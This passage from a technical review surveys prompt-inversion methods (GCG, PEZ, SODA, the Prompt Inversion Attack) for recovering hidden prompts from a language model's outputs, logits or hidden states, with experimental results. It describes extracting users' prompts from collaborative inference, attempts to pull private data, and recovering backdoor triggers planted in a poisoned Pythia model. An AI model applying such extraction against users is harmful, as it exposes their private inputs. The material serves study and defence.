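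That test counted any prompt that produced the comment as a success. Averaging may matter less for recovering the original prompt. In tests by Skapars and colleagues where logits were available, GCG recovered slightly more prompts exactly than ARCA did, and SODA recovered far more than either.

### The evil twins experiment

The soil prompt was one of 100 from Alpaca on which Melamed and colleagues tested GCG. For each prompt, they generated 100 outputs with Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model. They gave the outputs to GPT-4, which suggested five possible prompts, and drew one at random as the warm start. They also ran GCG from a cold start. To try to make the results more readable, they tested two changes, adding a fluency penalty and limiting the vocabulary to tokens that appear in ordinary English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens.

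They compared the results by KL divergence from the hidden prompt. The table shows how often each search came closer than the search it was compared with, counting ties as half a win.

| Search | Closer than GPT-4's guess | Closer than the plain warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 54% | 10% |
| Warm start | 92% | – |
| Warm start with fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| Warm start with English tokens only | 94% | 56% |

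A search that starts from GPT-4's guess needs only one useful replacement to beat it, which makes the 92% less surprising. Comparing the two starting points is more informative. When GCG started from random tokens, it did about as well as GPT-4 had done by reading the outputs, and it lost nine times out of ten to GCG started from GPT-4's guess.

The size of the improvement also matters. Here are two of the hidden prompts, with the guesses and the results of the search.

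| | Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |
| After GCG | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Hidden prompt | Give 5 examples of common family values. | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | Can you share examples of widely accepted family values? | 9.0 |
| After GCG | letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily | 2.2 |

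A divergence of 4.4 means a typical output is about 80 times less probable under the garbled prompt about stars than under the hidden prompt. For GPT-4's readable question, the factor is about 12 million.

Melamed and colleagues call such prompts evil twins, because they work like the originals but look like nonsense to a reader. Some still contain words that match the meaning of the original. GPT-4's guess about family values left out the number, and GCG put "Five" back. Similarly, the garbled soil prompt includes "két", Hungarian for "two". For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the cold start returned a string that contains "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and most of a Russian word for "used". The string's divergence was 7.5, compared with 28.3 for GPT-4's guess, a question about Hiroshima.

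Some searches did not end near the hidden prompt. For "I started eating healthier.", the warm start lowered the divergence from 41.8 to 23.9, which is still a poor match. For a question about the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God", GPT-4's guess already had a divergence of 1.2, and GCG returned it unchanged. The cold start ended at 36.8, presumably because the search could not build up a quotation word by word from random tokens.

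In a second set of tests, Melamed and colleagues used coding prompts and three other models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2B. They report similar results from warm starts on all three.

### Making the prompts readable

The fluency penalty removed many of the strange characters but usually made the match worse. Restricting the vocabulary removed the foreign scripts and had no clear effect on the match, since its 56% win rate over the plain warm start could easily be chance. The results still weren't sentences; one reads "great values some proved for family Family importance".

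Individual examples can mislead because each version of the search started from a guess drawn separately at random from GPT-4's five. On the question about atomic weapons, the search with the fluency penalty got down to 0.7 and the plain search only to 4.4, but the first had started at 6.3 and the second at 28.3. Over 100 prompts, these differences in starting guesses should largely even out.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain the gibberish with Bayes' rule. The probability that a question q led to an answer a is

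P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

Plain GCG maximizes only P(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question. It leaves out P(q), the probability that anyone would write the question. In logarithms, including P(q) is the same as adding a fluency penalty with a weight of 1.

They tested this on 371 short factual questions with Llama-3.2-1B, a small 2024 model they had fine-tuned on questions of the same kind. The search was given only the answer. From a random start, plain GCG often found prompts that made the answer much more probable than the real question did. Adding the penalty lowered that probability to about the real question's level, but the prompts were still gibberish. For the answer "Roger Federer", the search returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel".

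The missing term cannot be the whole explanation, because GCG did not reach readable questions from random tokens even when the corrected score favored them. With a warm start, the same search returned "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?", when the hidden question was about Wimbledon singles titles. The warm start came from a copy of Llama that Nando Tezoh and colleagues had trained to write questions from answers, so this success depended on something close to a trained inverter.

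Their own method draws replacements from a language model instead of using gradients. A language-model judge rated its questions the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. However, the method had the warm start, unlike the gradient methods in that comparison.

Bayes' rule also suggests how strong the penalty should be when there are many outputs. Each output adds evidence, but P(q) counts only once. Melamed and colleagues averaged the loss over 100 outputs, so the corresponding weight for the penalty is 0.01. Their main test used 0.05, five times as much, which may partly explain why the penalty hurt the match.

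### Moving the prompts to other models

GCG needs the model's weights, but the prompts it produces are text that anyone can paste into another model. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-started prompts from Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. The commercial models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024.

| Model | Prompts with the top rating | Prompts with the lowest rating |
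|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B (source of the prompts) | 71 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

Oddly, Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, the model the prompts came from. This is probably because the rating measures how well a response answers the original prompt, while the search aimed to reproduce Vicuna's outputs. A capable model can also guess what "cation of stars efect" is about from the words that survive. The comparison leaves out the natural baseline, GPT-4's unedited guesses, so the ratings cannot show how much of the success came from GCG.

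A second test measured transfer by KL divergence, using cold starts on Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. Melamed and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer well from larger models to smaller ones but badly in the other direction. Prompts found on the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Prompts found on the larger model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smaller one.

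But divergences were generally lower on the small model, so it is fairer to compare transferred prompts with those found on the destination model itself. This comparison removes most of the asymmetry. The small model's prompts were 44% worse on the large model (28.5 against 19.7), and the large model's were 35% worse on the small one (18.0 against 13.3).

### Which tokens do the work

A garbled prompt's effect depends on much of its apparent padding, as well as on a few keywords. When Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for an unknown token, the model's behavior generally changed more for the garbled prompts than for the originals.

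They also shuffled the tokens. On Pythia, the original prompts were more sensitive to word order than their garbled counterparts in all or nearly all cases. On Mistral-7B, this was true for only 25% of the prompts.

Rakotonirina and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion about padding. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B reproduce a particular continuation, then removed tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. About a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary. They then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common ones in turn, and 76% had at least one substitute that worked equally well.

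The two studies measure different things. KL divergence reflects any change in the probabilities of the outputs. Rakotonirina and colleagues used greedy decoding, where a change in the probabilities affects the output only if a different token becomes the most likely. A token can therefore affect the KL divergence and still look like padding under greedy decoding.

In one example, the original text ends with a critic's name, the word "wrote" and an opening quotation mark. Pythia continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." After pruning, the machine-made prompt for the same continuation is *pulls Ryan critics embry*, followed by an opening quotation mark. "Critics" hints at the subject, and the quotation mark signals that speech follows. Across the prompts, the last token could almost never be removed, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

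A person searching for a prompt may be able to spot the useful words by eye. The four researchers labeled the tokens that looked important, knowing the continuation but not the test results. Those tokens had a median of two working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest.

Natural text shows the same patterns. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) also found that natural and garbled prompts both depend heavily on one or two tokens, often nouns or the final punctuation mark, though the garbled prompts contained more tokens that are rare in the training data.

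### Results on later models

For that follow-up, Melamed and colleagues repeated the search on 17 open models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. They ran GCG for up to 500 steps on 1,200 prompts per model and kept the 77% of results with a divergence of 10 or less. This limit is generous, since GPT-4's guess about family values had a divergence of 9.0 on Vicuna and would have passed.

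Success varied widely between models. These are the shares of prompts that passed in the three model families with more than one size, before and after the base models were trained for chat.

| Family | Smallest model, base | Largest model, base | Smallest model, chat | Largest model, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) | 95% | 74% | 90% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 to 3 billion) | 74% | 53% | 64% | 52% |
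| Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 1.5 billion) | 56% | 44% | 90% | 90% |

Within a model family, the larger model was usually harder to match in the same number of steps, although Qwen's chat models were an exception. Melamed and colleagues tested no models above three billion parameters because the search needs so much GPU memory and computation.

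## Gradient descent on a continuous version of the prompt

GCG has to test its replacements one by one, because a token cannot change gradually. Relaxation avoids this by letting each position in the prompt hold a mixture of tokens, such as 60% "soil" and 40% "garden", whose proportions can change by any amount. The search can then follow the gradient directly, adjusting every position at every step. Afterwards it has to convert the mixtures back into real tokens, and most of these searches go wrong during that conversion.

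### Mixtures of tokens

A model normally looks up each token's embedding in a table with one row per token. A relaxed prompt replaces the lookup with a weighted average of all the rows. A weight of 1 on one token and 0 on the rest gives that token's embedding, so the relaxed prompts include every ordinary prompt.

The weights at each position have to be positive and add up to 1. The search usually ensures this by storing an unrestricted number z for each token and applying the softmax, as a model does to its logits. A low temperature again concentrates the weight on the tokens with the highest z. For a ten-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, the search adjusts 502,570 numbers at once, and a single forward and backward pass gives the gradient for all of them.

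A mixture of words can match the observed outputs even when none of its main words does so alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the vocabulary has three words, each embedding has two numbers, and the searcher has one position to fill. The loss is the squared difference between 2 and the first number of the embedding at that position.

| Input | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| lawn | (0, 0) | 4 |
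| garden | (4, 0) | 4 |
| soil (the hidden word) | (2, 3) | 0 |
| 50% lawn, 40% garden, 10% soil | (1.8, 0.3) | 0.04 |

The mixture is almost perfect, but its largest weight is on "lawn", the nearest real token, which has a loss of 4. The errors of "lawn" and "garden" cancel out, so giving "soil" more weight would barely lower the loss.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for such accidents. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that optimized embeddings for image prompts often lie where there is no valid token. The methods below differ mainly in how and how often they map embeddings back to real tokens.

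### Plain embedding search

The simplest method uses no weights and adjusts the embeddings directly, so they can take any value. In the version that Skapars and colleagues tested, the search starts from random vectors and stops when their output matches the observed one. It only afterwards replaces each vector with the nearest real token. The search can therefore match the observed output perfectly and still return the wrong prompt.

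Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied this failure on the smallest GPT-2 model. Their search used the hidden states, the vectors that the model's last layer computes at every position of the prompt. This is easier than working from output logits, because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the search can recover one token at a time. For each token, the search optimized an embedding and then tested nearby real tokens, closest first, until one reproduced the hidden state.

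The search recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 nearby tokens per position. It recovered 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 nearby tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the wider choice of tokens, but the extra steps helped too, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 tokens per position gave about 84%. The search over 10,000 tokens was also partly brute force, because that is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

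Most errors were on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings are crowded together, so a small error in the optimized embedding is enough to select the wrong token. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits have more space around them, and the search recovered these tokens more reliably.

Testing real tokens during the search works better than waiting until the end. SIPIT, a method by Nikolaou and colleagues for the same problem, converts the embedding to a real token at every step and rules out tokens that fail. Słowikowski and Majewski compared SIPIT with their own methods on 100 prompts. SIPIT recovered all of them, while their own most thorough search recovered 96.

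### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced PEZ, which computes every gradient at a real prompt. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt and repeats three steps:

1. Find the real token nearest to each embedding in the copy.
2. Run the model on those real tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Use that gradient to move the copy.

After the last round, it returns the real tokens nearest to the copy.

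The copy lets small movements add up. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, the copy starts at 0, and each gradient step moves it by 0.2. After three steps the copy is at 0.6, which is closer to the token at 1, so the prompt changes. If the search instead snapped back to the nearest token after every step, it would move from 0 to 0.2 and back forever. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, where the same problem arises.

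PEZ scores only real tokens, so a misleading mixture, such as one of "lawn" and "garden", cannot steer the search toward itself. But the gradient at a real token only shows how the score changes near that token, and PEZ applies it to a continuous copy that may be some distance away.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find short prompts that recreate a picture, with CLIP similarity as the score. They did not design it to recover original prompts. On web images, its eight-token prompts gave pictures with an average similarity of 0.697 to the targets, nearly as high as the 0.707 from CLIP Interrogator's prompts of about 77 tokens. PEZ's prompts mixed gibberish with useful words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture that showed both.

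### The Prompt Inversion Attack

When several computers jointly run a model, each one passes its intermediate results to the next. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, showed how a participant could recover a user's prompt from those results. Their attack starts with an embedding search that minimizes

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − eₜ‖²

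Here v is the continuous prompt, A is the intermediate result that the participant received, F is the part of the model that produced it, and eₜ is the embedding of token t. The first term measures the mismatch with A. The second, whose strength is set by λ, penalizes each position in v for its distance from the nearest token embedding. The attack also keeps every number in v within the range found in real embeddings.

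In the three-word example, a λ of 0.1 would raise the mixture's loss from 0.04 to 0.37 and leave the loss of "soil" at zero, so the mixture would no longer look nearly perfect. However, the penalty pulls each embedding towards the nearest token, which here is "lawn".

The attack's second stage can correct this kind of error. It goes through the prompt from left to right, and at each position it tests the ten real tokens nearest to the embedding, plus ten that a language model suggests as the next word. It keeps the token that best reproduces A. In the example, it would test all three words and find "soil".

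Qu and colleagues tried the attack on 150 airline reviews, using the intermediate results from the 60th layer of Llama-65B, a large open model from 2023. Plain embedding search recovered 38.5% of the tokens. Adding only the restrictions on the embeddings raised this to 54.9%, and adding only the second stage raised it to 65.1%. Adding both raised it to 88.4%.

Those results depend on having a vector for every position, which lets the participant check each token separately. But the logits after the end of a prompt depend on all its tokens. When Skapars and colleagues adapted the attack to logits, its second stage had to choose the first token while the later positions still held continuous embeddings that might be wrong. This stage also made only one pass through the prompt, so it could not correct early mistakes.

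### SODA step by step

SODA stands for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam. A "one-hot" list of weights has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, which is how a relaxed prompt represents an ordinary token. Adam is a standard gradient descent method. For every number it adjusts, it keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v.

The steps below use the settings that Skapars and colleagues chose for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters.

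1. Set every z to 0, so that all tokens have equal weight at every position. Set m and v to 0 as well.
2. Turn the z values into weights with a temperature of 0.05, and run the model on the resulting mixture.
3. Compute the gradient g of the score with respect to every z.
4. Update the averages: m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.995v + 0.005g².
5. Move every z: z ← z − 0.03 × m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
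6. Shrink every z towards zero: z ← 0.98z.
7. Take the token with the highest z at each position, and run the model on this real prompt. If the score is zero, apart from rounding error, return the prompt.
8. After every 50 steps, set m and v back to 0. After every 1,500 steps, also replace every z with a small random number, which restarts the search.
9. Go back to step 2. After 100,000 steps, stop and return the tokens with the highest z.

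In step 5, Adam divides by √v, so the size of an update depends little on the size of the gradient. This compensates for gradients that are all small, which may explain why SODA can use softmax weights. Qu and colleagues had rejected softmax weights after proving that, under certain assumptions, they make the gradients very small. They also found that an older softmax search recovered at most 0.4% of the tokens from intermediate results of Llama-7B.

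Because m and v start at zero, both are too low at first. Adam normally corrects for this bias, but SODA omits the correction. At these settings √v is too low by a larger factor than m, so the steps are longer than corrected ones. If the gradient stayed constant, the first step would be 1.4 times as long, the twelfth about three times and the fiftieth about twice. The reset begins another round of long steps. It also clears the accumulated direction in m, which lets the search change direction sharply.

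The shrinking in step 6, known as weight decay, removes tokens whose z values the gradient no longer increases. Without further updates from the gradient, a z value halves in about 34 steps. The low temperature magnifies the effect on the weights. If one token's z falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while another's stays at 0.8, the ratio between their weights changes by a factor of about 3,000. Skapars and colleagues describe the decay, the softmax and the start from zero as ways to encourage sparsity, meaning that only a few tokens have any real weight.

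The check in step 7 does not use the mixture's score, so a near-perfect mixture of "lawn" and "garden" would not end the search. The check also saves time when the search is going well, because SODA can stop once the right tokens have the highest weights at their positions, even if those weights are not yet close to 1.

### What each part of SODA contributes

Skapars and colleagues removed parts of SODA to see how much each one mattered. They used TinyStories-33M and 10,000 prompts of random tokens, with 1,000 at each length from one to ten tokens. Each search had access to all the logits for one output token.

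| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| With Adam's bias correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Softmax weights only, with none of the other three changes | 23.4% |
| Plain embedding search | 24.6% |

Softmax weights alone did no better than plain embedding search, so SODA's advantage comes from how it searches the space of mixtures. Skapars and colleagues conclude that the softmax helps only because it makes the other three changes possible. That is plausible for decay, since a z of zero is neutral in a softmax, whereas an embedding of all zeros has no special meaning. But resets and uncorrected steps would work just as well on embeddings, and Skapars and colleagues did not test that combination.

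Restoring the bias correction lowered the success rate by almost as much as removing the resets did, and both changes may well remove the same benefit. Without resets, the extra step length from the missing correction fades within a few hundred iterations, and with the correction in place, a reset no longer lengthens the steps. SODA seems to need repeated bursts of large steps, perhaps to escape from prompts that no small change improves.

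Decay makes those bursts useful. With resets and uncorrected steps but no decay, SODA did slightly worse than with softmax weights alone. One likely reason is that long steps leave many tokens with high z values, and without decay nothing lowers them.

### SODA and the other searches

Skapars and colleagues ran four other methods on the same random prompts, again with the logits of one output token.

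| Method | How it searches | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | Softmax mixtures, with a check on real tokens | 79.5% |
| Prompt Inversion Attack | Restricted embeddings, then greedy replacement | 19.7% |
| PEZ | Continuous copy, with gradients from real tokens | 14.1% |
| GCG | Single-token replacements across all positions | 11.8% |
| ARCA | Single-token replacements, position by position | 10.1% |

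A tenth of the prompts had only one token, so a method could score 10% by solving only those. GCG and ARCA scored barely higher. GCG got 29.1% of individual tokens right, which suggests that it often became stuck at a partly correct prompt. GCG and ARCA each ran the model about 490,000 times per prompt, so GCG had many chances to try prompts.

Skapars and colleagues take the results as evidence that searching a continuous space is better than moving from one real prompt to another. The low scores for PEZ and the Prompt Inversion Attack complicate that conclusion, because both add safeguards to embedding search yet recovered fewer prompts than the plain version, which recovered 24.6%. The choice of optimizer may explain the difference. In the pseudocode from Skapars and colleagues, plain embedding search uses Adam, while PEZ and the Prompt Inversion Attack take simple gradient steps. Wen and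 colleagues had used a variant of Adam when they ran PEZ on images, so PEZ might have done better here with that optimizer.

The prompts were random tokens, and every search started without an informed guess. This also matters for GCG, because Melamed and colleagues got their best results with it by starting from GPT-4's guess, and nobody can make an informed guess at a random string. The comparison therefore shows which method searches best without a good first guess. The gap might be smaller with one.

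With only the text of 25 output tokens instead of logits, SODA's rate on the same prompts fell from 79.5% to 3.6%.

In *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, Denamganaï and Subr (2026) consider exact match too strict a goal for inversion from text, so they look for any prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text of 20 tokens. Their method, DLMI, also uses softmax mixtures, but it adds random noise to the z values to imitate sampling. It learns a separate temperature for each position during the search, while SODA uses one fixed temperature throughout. Lowering the temperature brings the mixtures closer to real tokens but makes the gradients more erratic.

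Denamganaï and Subr report that DLMI works reliably on several open models with prompts of 10 and 80 tokens. Finding a prompt this way gives little evidence about whether a search could find the original.

### Longer prompts and larger models

SODA's success rate falls as the prompt gets longer, quickly on some models. These are the exact-match rates for random prompts on five models, with the logits available and up to 100,000 steps per search.

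| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 Small (85 million parameters) | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 99.9% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 87.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 74.1% | 42.4% |

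The decline mostly comes later on TinyStories-33M. The average is 99.6% for prompts of one to five tokens and 79.5% for prompts of one to ten, so prompts of six to ten tokens must have averaged about 59%. Skapars and colleagues found that the number of steps SODA needs grows exponentially with prompt length. For the longest prompts, thousands of steps could pass before any search succeeded.

Larger models are not always harder to invert. GPT-2 XL has almost 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and was about equally easy to invert. It was also easier to invert than Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which is a third of its size. Skapars and colleagues think vocabulary size is a better guide to difficulty than parameter count. Qwen's vocabulary is about three times as large as GPT-2's, so it allows about 250 times as many five-token prompts.

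Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two Qwen models share a vocabulary, and SODA succeeded much less often on the larger one with five-token prompts. The test also included only two vocabulary sizes, so the effect of vocabulary can't be separated from other differences between the model families. All five models are small by current standards, and the results give little basis for predicting how SODA would perform on a model a hundred times larger.

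The first and last tokens of a prompt were the easiest to recover, and most failures were in the middle. The last token probably has the strongest influence on the next-token logits. Skapars and colleagues have no explanation for why the first token was easy to recover, but they saw the same pattern with other search methods.

### Natural text

Prompts in ordinary language are easier to recover than random tokens, even without a fluency penalty. On TinyStories-33M, SODA's recovery rate was 95.7% for children's stories and 87.6% for Reddit comments, compared with 79.5% for random tokens. Skapars and colleagues suspect this is because the logits retain more information about the kind of text the model learned from.

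With 100 starting points per search, the longest passage they recovered had 17 tokens and came from a children's story, in which one character asks another, "Do you want to play with me?" The longest from the Reddit comments had 13 tokens. They list these as examples and do not say how many passages they tried, so readers cannot tell how often to expect such a result.

### Private data and planted triggers

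Skapars and colleagues tested whether SODA could extract personal details from prompts, using invented names, addresses, account numbers and the like. The prompts had 15 to 24 tokens, well beyond the lengths at which SODA is reliable. Neither SODA nor any other method recovered a complete prompt. About 2.6% of the tokens in SODA's answers were correct.

The reported recovery rate for private tokens alone is 3.0%. In the breakdown by type of information, however, SODA recovered 139 of 20,272 private tokens, or 0.7%, compared with 2.9% of other tokens. The higher figure may be an average over prompts, some of which contain only one or two private tokens. By either measure, SODA recovered isolated pieces of names and numbers, which would rarely be enough to identify anyone.

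By contrast, Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that unusual strings such as passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary words. Their searcher had a hidden state for every position, so a distinctive token left its own trace. A searcher with only the logits at the end of the prompt has to infer an account number from its effect on the next word, and that effect may be slight.

SODA did better at finding backdoor triggers. Skapars and colleagues tested it on a version of Pythia-1.4B that the organizers of a 2023 competition had trained to produce harmful outputs in response to particular phrases. Given the logits of those outputs, SODA recovered several triggers exactly, each in fewer than 1,000 steps. The triggers were short, and the training had tied each one closely to its output. They list six successes without giving the number of attempts, so the test shows that recovery is possible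 but not how reliable it is.

They also propose using SODA to check complaints like the one about the insulting quiz model. If SODA finds no prompt that leads to the reported output, the developer can use its past success rate to estimate how likely it is that none exists. SODA found every prompt of up to three tokens on TinyStories-33M, so a failed search there would be strong evidence that no such prompt exists. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it misses 58% of five-token prompts, so a failed search there would tell the developer little. A real complaint would probably concern a longer prompt, and the user would quote text without logits.

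## When matching outputs identify the original prompt

The test questions used by Nando Tezoh and colleagues included "who won the 2018 formula 1 french grand pix tournament" and "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion". Their data gives "Sebastian Vettel" as the answer to both. (Lewis Hamilton won that race, but the error doesn't change the search problem.) Someone who has only the answer cannot tell which question led to it. One of the warm-started searches returned the same text for both: "who the most professional racing driver is in the world?"

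A better score would not help here, because both questions fit the output. To choose between candidates that fit, the searcher needs either more output or some idea of which prompts people write.

### Weighing fit against plausibility

Under Bayes' rule, the searcher scores each candidate prompt by adding its log-likelihood (how well it fits the output) to its log-prior (how likely someone was to write it). The candidate with the highest score is the most probable.

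Here is an invented example with two candidates.

| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Log-prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural prompt | −40 | −30 | −70 |
| Garbled prompt | −36 | −90 | −126 |

The garbled prompt makes the output about 55 times as probable as the natural prompt does. But its wording is so implausible that the natural prompt is still more probable overall, by 56 nats, or odds of about 2 × 10²⁴ to one. Plain GCG, which scores only the likelihood, would select the garbled prompt.

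Such extreme odds are only as reliable as the prior. The usual prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text, which measures how ordinary the text is. This is a poor guide if the hidden prompt was meant to be unusual. For example, SODA recovered backdoor triggers including "older filter then brands external" and "jtomJ08AcdLxcW", and this prior would count heavily against both.

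The prior also does little to separate one natural prompt from another. Suppose a paraphrase of the natural prompt has a log-likelihood of −40.5 and a log-prior of −31. The original is then only 4.5 times as probable as the paraphrase. With 20 such paraphrases, the original is still the best single candidate, but its probability is only 18%, so the searcher could be confident about the prompt's meaning and still probably be wrong about its wording.

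More outputs make the hidden prompt easier to identify. Each output sampled from it raises its log-probability relative to another candidate's by, on average, the KL divergence between the two prompts' output distributions. If the prior gives a paraphrase a log-probability 3 higher than the hidden prompt's and the divergence is 0.01, it takes about 300 outputs for the two to become equally probable.

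The divergence for the garbled soil prompt was 3.7, so the 100 outputs that Melamed and colleagues used would give the original a lead of about 370. Those outputs were enough to identify the original as the better of the two without a prior. GCG returned the garbled prompt because it never reached the original.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues use Bayes' rule to sample plausible questions instead of looking for the single best one. Their method, Metropolis-Hastings sampling, proposes a small edit to the current question and compares the joint probability of each version and the answer. It accepts a more probable version, and accepts one that is half as probable about half the time, with a correction for how often it proposes each edit. In the long run, it visits each question in proportion to its probability given the answer.

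A searcher could use this to see how many different questions fit, but the method accepted only about 2% of the proposed edits in these tests. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that the runs started close to good questions. It also means each run moves slowly, so judging the range of alternatives would take many runs from different starting points.

### What the injectivity theorem proves

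A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that language models almost always have this property when the output is the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this vector.

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. It has three further conditions:

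- The functions inside the network are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
- The starting weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, the probability that any two different prompts share a last hidden state is zero.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a sine wave is zero only at isolated points. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random weights therefore have zero probability of making the two hidden states coincide. Because there are finitely many pairs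 of prompts, the probability that any pair coincides is also zero. They also show that gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with none, so the result still holds after training.

Someone can still build a model that has collisions. For example, if two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other in the prompt doesn't change the output.

SODA compares next-token probabilities, which come one step after the hidden state. Hu and colleagues extend the theorem to cover that step. They also show that the hidden prompt is the only one that minimizes the expected loss, which is the average over every output that prompt could produce. This assumes that the model samples at temperature 1 from its full distribution and that nobody filters the outputs. With a finite set of outputs, another prompt can have a lower loss by chance.

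The theorem treats weights and hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that rounding can merge two hidden states only if it moves one of them by at least half the distance between them. In tests with up to 100,000 texts on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at the models' normal precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits caused a small number of collisions.

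Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because the hidden states can still take finely spaced values when the weights are rounded.

Their main test compared about five billion pairs of prompts. They also took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in either test. This is strong evidence for the prompts they tried, but single-token prompts alone make 34 billion pairs with the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a family of open Google models.

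Even when a hidden state is unique to one prompt, finding that prompt may be hard. SIPIT recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, but it used the hidden state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last hidden state to future work.

### Why the same is not true of text

When the model chooses a token, it discards most of the information in the hidden state. With GPT-2's vocabulary and greedy decoding, the first output token has 50,257 possible values, but there are 127 trillion three-token prompts. On average, about 2.5 billion of these prompts produce each first output token. A second output token would reduce the average to about 50,000, and a third would reduce it to one. Real outputs are spread much less evenly across the possibilities, so in practice identifying the prompt takes many more tokens.

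The softmax gives every token some probability, so if replies are sampled and the software doesn't exclude unlikely tokens, any prompt can produce any text. A reply can then make a candidate prompt very improbable but cannot rule it out.

In the TinyStories-33M tests that varied the amount of output, Skapars and colleagues also measured how often SODA found a wrong prompt with a perfect score. The hidden prompts had one to three random tokens. The next table shows the results for greedy text without logits. Its middle column is calculated from their reported exact-match and error rates.

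| Output tokens | Searches that reached a perfect score | Share of those with the wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 39% | 98.2% |
| 5 | about 27% | 78.6% |
| 10 | about 18% | 48.8% |
| 25 | about 17% | 15.0% |
| 50 | about 17% | 0% |

With one output token, a perfect match was almost no evidence that the search had found the original prompt. With 50 tokens, all of the roughly 500 perfect matches were the original prompt, which suggests that perfect matches are wrong less than about 0.6% of the time under these conditions. The larger problem with 50 tokens was that five in six searches found no perfect match.

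Logits eliminated false matches with far fewer output tokens. With the most likely token's logit at each position, 78.6% of the perfect scores came from wrong prompts when one output token was used, and none did with two or more. With the top two logits, there were no false matches even for one output token, so two logits were enough to confirm the right prompt. However, SODA found that prompt in only 4.4% of those searches.

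Skapars and colleagues ran this test only on short random prompts. False matches may be more common for ordinary instructions, because an instruction, unlike a random string, has obvious paraphrases that could easily lead to the same greedy reply. Longer prompts also have far more alternatives that could produce the same output.

### Where the prior comes from

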